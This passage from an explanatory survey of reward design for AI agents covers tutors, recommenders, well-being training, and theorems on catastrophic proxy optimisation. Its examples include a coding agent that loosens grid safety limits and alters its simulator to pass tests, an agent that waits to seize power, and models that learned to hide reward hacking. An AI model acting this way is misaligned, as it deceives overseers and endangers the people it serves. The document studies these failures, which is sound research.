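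The agent also became slightly worse at keeping secrets, which was not one of the three social dimensions in its reward. On a scale from −10 to 0, it averaged −0.61 across all 90 scenarios, compared with −0.09 for imitation.

A more serious weakness is that the method rewards remarks for being effective. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation, and so might get a high weight. The reward also ignores whether the other party achieved their own goal, except when this affects the relationship. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulation, and suggest testing such agents in conversations with people.

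### Tutors and later test scores

Teaching has an outcome that a later test can measure. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained tutors called EDUARDO by measuring whether a simulated student could solve a new problem after the lesson. The student was a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which made real mistakes in mathematics instead of pretending to be confused. The tutor's basic reward for an improvement was

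(success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

If the student improves from 40% to 70%, the reward is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. During the test, the researchers hid everything the tutor had said, so only the student's own notes could help. In an earlier method, the student retook the same problem with the tutor's words still visible, so the easiest way for the tutor to raise its reward was to give the answer.

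A model can keep a bad habit even when scoring a later outcome removes the incentive for it. With the new test but no further rules, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so the model kept doing what it already did. Macina and colleagues therefore added a penalty for stating something false or giving away the solution.

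After training, the tutors asked students to justify their answers more than twice as often as before. They also largely stopped phasing out their help through steps such as setting independent work. Phasing out help benefits students on later problems, but the reward covered only one problem. On a learned measure of teaching quality, the largest tutor's replies scored higher than human teachers' replies 89% of the time, but this comparison did not test whether real students learned more.

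*StudentSim* (2026) reports a small chess test with people in which a tutor trained with a purpose-built student simulator gave better results than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, or one with no reinforcement learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, calls the need for a believable simulated student the most overlooked part of training and testing tutors.

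### Recommenders and return visits

Companies that recommend content can observe what real users do later, but when a user returns a week later, it is hard to tell which of the earlier recommendations caused the visit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, looked for earlier signs of long-term engagement.

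The researchers studied users who had been active on at most one day a week, and asked what those who later became regular users had done differently. Clicking on more things was associated with becoming a regular user, but the association turned negative once the researchers adjusted for how much content each person had seen. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth remained positively associated. One of the resulting rewards is a discounted sum of the valuable actions, such as saving an image, that a user takes later in the same session. In a live experiment, this reward increased sessions with meaningful activity by 0.24% among core users and 0.48% among others, and raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%.

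Another reward penalised recommendations that people opened and closed within a second. Overall results on the home page improved at first, but over a longer period, activity and return visits fell among less active users. Wang and colleagues then shortened the one-second limit to half a second for less active users, and in a month-long test the trends were positive for both these users and more active ones.

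However, people can return to an app without being better off. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. The campaign changed which videos people saw, and the evidence suggests the recommender learned from their responses and became better at holding their attention. Late-night use rose and stayed higher. Under a reward for return visits, this would count as a success, but the study did not measure whether users were better or worse off.

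### Asking people later

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that most preference data used to train chatbots record short-term preferences. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They give the example of someone who repeatedly asks whether a romantic interest's mixed signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, even though no single answer would get a bad rating.

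They suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Signs in a single reply:** Does it help the user consider another person's perspective, or separate emotional support from agreement? Researchers would have to check that these signs predict later well-being.
- **Predicted outcomes:** A model estimates from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The safe shaping formula can turn these estimates into more frequent rewards, but someone still has to define a good outcome.
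- **Reported outcomes:** People say days or weeks later whether they regret what they did, and training favours conversations that led to less regret.

Reported outcomes come closest to what the designer wants to know, but a person's regret depends on many things besides the chatbot. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up answers may be sparse and biased, that collecting them could threaten privacy, and that training for well-being can become paternalistic. They would make the mode optional, have the chatbot explain why it disagrees, and let the user overrule it. They have not trained such a system, so it is unclear whether enough people would answer the follow-ups for it to work.

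The proposal also calls for limits on harm to others, because current training mostly ignores such harm. Asking users follow-up questions would not reveal it. If a chatbot persuades a user to cut off a friend, the user might report weeks later that they have no regrets, and nobody would ask the friend.

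## Whether outcome-based rewards are safe in capable agents

Asking people weeks later how things turned out can bring a reward closer to what they want. Marklund and colleagues argue that such improvements won't be enough for a sufficiently capable agent. They prove that, under certain conditions, any fixed outcome-based reward leads to catastrophe unless it contains an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences.

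The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens those limits, which reduces the number of outages, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent scores well on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has grown. A less competent agent would have struggled to get any code change accepted.

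A designer who foresaw this could penalise it. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix a failure once it is known, but think there are too many possible failures to identify in advance.

### How much information a safe reward needs

The argument starts from the premise that the intended reward is too complex to write down, so the agent gets a proxy. The proxy contains only the information about the intended reward that the designer put into it. For example, saying which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit. The designer also fixes the proxy before the agent learns how its environment works. A very capable agent then finds whichever policy earns the most proxy reward, and that policy may lead to outcomes nobody assessed.

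Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if the average intended reward falls below a safety threshold t, which lies between the averages that two different robots would get. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but doing little harm. The second is a superintelligent robot with a random reward function. It would do everything in its power to rearrange the world to score highly on that function, and the result might look nothing like the world we know.

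Let b be the average intended reward from maximising the best reward function chosen in ignorance, plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring it about on purpose, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. The theorem states that an agent that fully maximises its proxy can reach the threshold only if

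information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × [t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe reward needs at least 2.33 million bits.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Telling the agent about one good outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the designer needs a list of alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

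| Threshold t | Level b | Attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 233 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.0 million bits |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,600 bits |

Even 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. Supplying that much information would take at least 2.3 million yes-or-no comparisons, but a reward model that starts out as a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing, some of it about what people want.

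Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the information needed to pick out an acceptable outcome, which can be far less than a full description requires. The part in brackets reaches a terabyte only if acceptable outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among all possible histories, since most histories are meaningless noise, but a designer could presumably rule out most of the noise with a short description. Whether such a description helps depends on the theorem's assumptions.

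### A revised definition of catastrophe

The theorem defines catastrophe partly by what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, now call this approach problematic, because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. Their new definition, from November 2026, uses two other reference values. The baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences and is as simple as possible to describe. Performance is η-catastrophic if it is at or below

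η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

where η (eta) runs from 0 to 1. In a small simulated grid with one place that people want to be near and another they want to avoid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that averages 3.9 has undone half of the benefit, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. An agent that averages 7.7, perhaps because it knocked over a vase, has undone only about 1%.

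They also consider Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose someone has spent a long time building a city. A very short program could describe a world in which every block is random, or one that contains only air. Neither would contain the city, and almost everyone would see its loss as a catastrophe. But a designer who is terrified of spiders would find a city of spider-shaped buildings even worse, and a very short program is unlikely to describe either city.

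The new definition doesn't change how likely the theorem's conclusion is. Under the theorem's assumptions, any outcome chosen without regard to people's preferences has the same average reward, so the old and new reference points for a bad result are the same.

### Testing the assumptions

The most questionable assumption is that the intended rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, an agent that learned people dislike a blocked corridor on Monday would have learned nothing about Tuesday. But real preferences have patterns, and a short rule such as "don't block people" covers a huge number of outcomes.

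Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the most attainable group. They argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In the extreme version they analyse, where nothing happens by chance, grouping then makes no difference to p.

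This step is doubtful for the coding agent. In the theorem's model, an outcome is a whole history of observations, including the exact wording of every user request. The agent can't control the wording, so it has little chance of producing any particular history. But differences in wording alone hardly matter to the people who depend on the grid, so histories that differ only in wording can be grouped together. The agent may be able to reach some history in a group almost every time. If it can do this for even one group, p is close to 1 and the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits. The theorem then wouldn't rule out a safe reward, though one might still be hard to write.

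The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes an agent could reach. But Marklund and colleagues point out in the November paper that people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves and evolved to need the oxygen that Earth already had. An agent that starts in such a world may reach desirable outcomes more easily than the theorem assumes. This objection is weaker for an agent so powerful that its starting point hardly matters.

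The agent in the theorem maximises a fixed proxy after learning about its environment. Companies often stop training a model before they release it, and the released model doesn't explicitly maximise a reward while people use it. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues do not establish when such models are safe.

### Doubts about a general catastrophe

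Researchers disagree considerably about how likely such catastrophes are. Marklund and colleagues cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose 2024 talk *Debunking the "dumb superintelligence" myth* challenges the idea of a machine that is very good at getting results but unable to understand what people meant. The theorem also covers an agent that knows exactly what people meant and still maximises the proxy, so Mitchell's objection is more relevant to whether a real superintelligent system would work that way.

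They also cite Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), which argues that developers have an advantage because they can inspect and change a neural network directly. The designer in the theorem can only supply a reward.

Another reason for doubt is that proving a bad proxy exists doesn't show that one is likely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. Of the four possible settings, people value three at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent could agree with people about the first three and value the crash at 1. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a single error of this kind would still be enough to make the proxy a bad one.

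Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, any error rate that allows even one wrong state also allows a catastrophic proxy, meaning one whose maximisation leads to the worst state. If people consider many states perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of them and at least one other state, provided that people distinguish at least three levels of value. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy always exists, however small the permitted error. They prove this by adding a very narrow spike of high value at the worst point. They say this isn't a particularly natural proxy, and that their results don't show how often training would produce one.

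Maximising an incomplete proxy can even make things better. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In their model, resources are limited and the proxy omits some features that people value. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

Suppose people value x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. People who started with 2 of each are better off, because their total rises from 4 to 4.25, but people who started with 3 of each are worse off, because theirs falls from 6 to 4.25.

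Neth therefore proposes a different condition under which maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Some feature that the proxy omits must be above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the present. This condition seems plausible for many things people care about, but the result covers only the long run and doesn't establish how bad the harm would be.

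### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

The same agent and proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't maximise the proxy fully. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts with an even mix of the policies that look best before it has learned anything, and then chooses a new mix that maximises

λ × average proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting mix

Here λ (lambda) is the optimisation pressure. The probability of each policy becomes proportional to e^(λ × its proxy reward).

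Suppose a robot has a million possible plans. Half do nothing useful and score 0 on both the proxy and the intended reward. All but one of the others help slightly and score 1 on both. The last plan exploits a loophole and scores 3 on the proxy but −100 on the intended reward.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of using the loophole | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
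| 2 | 0.01% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 4.2% | −3.2 |
| 10 | 99.9% | −99.9 |

Moderate pressure makes the helpful plans more common while the loophole stays rare. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the policies in the starting mix sometimes differ in quality, some proxy and some positive λ will do better than that mix, however little information the designer can supply. But they construct the proxy in their proof by adding random noise to the intended reward. Their result doesn't guarantee that a designer's actual proxy will help, or provide a way to find a safe λ without measuring the intended reward. The penalties for correlated proxies had the same difficulty.

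Cross and colleagues also suggest limiting optimisation with a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the top share of actions instead of taking the best one. In the example, a quantilizer that chose from the top 10% of plans would use the loophole once in 100,000 tries, for an average intended reward of about 1. One that chose from the top ten plans would use it once in ten tries, for an average of −9.1. As with λ, the designer has to decide how much to limit optimisation, and a stricter limit gives up some of what a capable agent could achieve.

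### Learning what people want during use

The theorem assumes that the designer specifies the reward only once. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep updating its proxy while in use. It could get feedback from the designer on its actions, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. The designer would then have less to specify in advance, but the researchers leave open when this approach would prevent catastrophe.

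Neth describes a simpler version called "chill optimization". People let the agent maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when things start getting worse, and try to write a better proxy before starting again. They need to know whether things are improving, but not by how much, and the agent must let them stop it.

This approach works best for harm that builds up slowly and visibly. It would probably work less well on the energy grid, where people would see fewer outages for months and the first clear sign of trouble might be the blackout. An agent that learns from people's reactions could also change what they want, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of the app that turned a sceptic into a believer.

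### Rewarding actions instead of outcomes

Another response is to reward the agent's actions instead of their outcomes. An agent rewarded for imitating a careful engineer has no incentive to loosen the grid's safety limits unless the engineer would, and it gains nothing from extreme outcomes because they don't affect its score. Action-based rewards are therefore safer on Marklund and colleagues' account, but their theorem covers only outcome-based rewards and doesn't prove that action-based ones are safe.

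The drawback is that a designer can't reward the steps of a method that nobody knows, as in the earlier example of curing cancer. A designer could reward outcomes and prohibit certain actions, but the agent could still exploit gaps in the prohibitions.

Rewarding actions can also encourage unwanted planning if the agent adds up its rewards over time. A delivery robot that earns a point whenever it gives way to someone could earn more by seeking out crowded corridors. The designer could avoid this by having the robot consider only its next action, but the robot would then be much worse at tasks that require planning.

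### Rewards modelled on human social instincts

Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that, besides the distinction between outcomes and actions, it matters whether a reward is "behaviorist", meaning that it depends only on visible actions or the state of the world. The +10 for a delivery and a penalty for entering an occupied corridor are both behaviorist. A behaviorist reward meant to punish lying punishes the agent only for getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn that it benefits from breaking rules when nobody notices, and eventually to behave well only while it waits for a chance to seize power.

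People can feel rewarded or punished by their own thoughts. Byrnes describes two such social rewards:

- **Sympathy Reward:** People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away.
- **Approval Reward:** People feel proud when they imagine how someone they admire would see them, even if that person never finds out.

In one of Byrnes's thought experiments, a supernatural being offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever know, and the aliens are too far away to affect anyone on Earth. Byrnes would still refuse, because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant in itself. An agent with a behaviorist reward would get no negative signal from that thought.

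Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to recognise other people mainly when they are present, and that it keeps using what it learned when they are absent but stops updating it. This is meant to explain why people don't learn to ignore suffering they can't see. A delivery robot designed this way might learn, while people are around, what it means to delay someone, and then get a penalty whenever it predicted that it was delaying someone, even if nobody complained.

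These rewards can produce desires about how things happen as well as how they end up. Byrnes contrasts wanting humans to remain in control with wanting them to be in control eventually. An agent could satisfy the second desire by taking power now and giving it back later. Marklund and colleagues' theorem could still apply to a fixed reward for keeping people in control throughout, because an outcome in the theorem can be a whole history.

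Byrnes doesn't claim to have a complete design. Approval Reward can also lead people to scheme and deceive in order to impress others, and what makes someone proud depends on whom they admire. A designer would need a reliable way to read an agent's thoughts, and there is a serious risk that the agent would learn to make them harder to read. In earlier experiments, training pressure on language models' written reasoning taught some of them to conceal reward hacking. Byrnes also bases the proposal on a type of brain-like AI that nobody has built, though he thinks the argument would apply to language models that got most of their abilities from reinforcement learning.

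### What this means for welfare and side-effect terms

A reward that includes other people's welfare is still a proxy, even if it leaves nothing out. Cross and colleagues prove that an agent can value everything people value and still choose badly, because it makes different trade-offs than people would. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Such an agent at least avoids waste, since it ends up where nothing can improve without something else getting worse.

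The delivery robot could make the same mistake even if its designer had measured people's preferences accurately. Suppose the robot divides a ten-hour day between making deliveries and leaving the corridor clear, and that people value the product of the two. With 4 hours of deliveries and 6 clear hours, the day is worth 24. An extra delivery hour would add 6, and an extra clear hour would add 4. The designer uses those numbers as fixed weights, so the robot's reward is

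6 × delivery hours + 4 × clear hours

Spending one more hour on deliveries, and leaving the corridor clear for one hour less, raises the day's value to 25. But the robot's reward keeps rising until it delivers for all ten hours, when the corridor is never clear and the day is worth 0. The reward's weights were correct for small changes from the original schedule, but a capable agent can make much larger changes.

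Side-effect penalties are also proxies, since a designer chooses the baseline, the measure and the weight. But a penalty for departing from what would have happened without the agent may fall outside Marklund and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the proxy depends on the environment only through the intended reward. This penalty depends on the environment directly, so it can reflect information that people have already built into their surroundings and that the designer hasn't written down. This is an advantage over a fixed list of things to protect, but the penalty also makes the agent keep things that people would have liked it to change.
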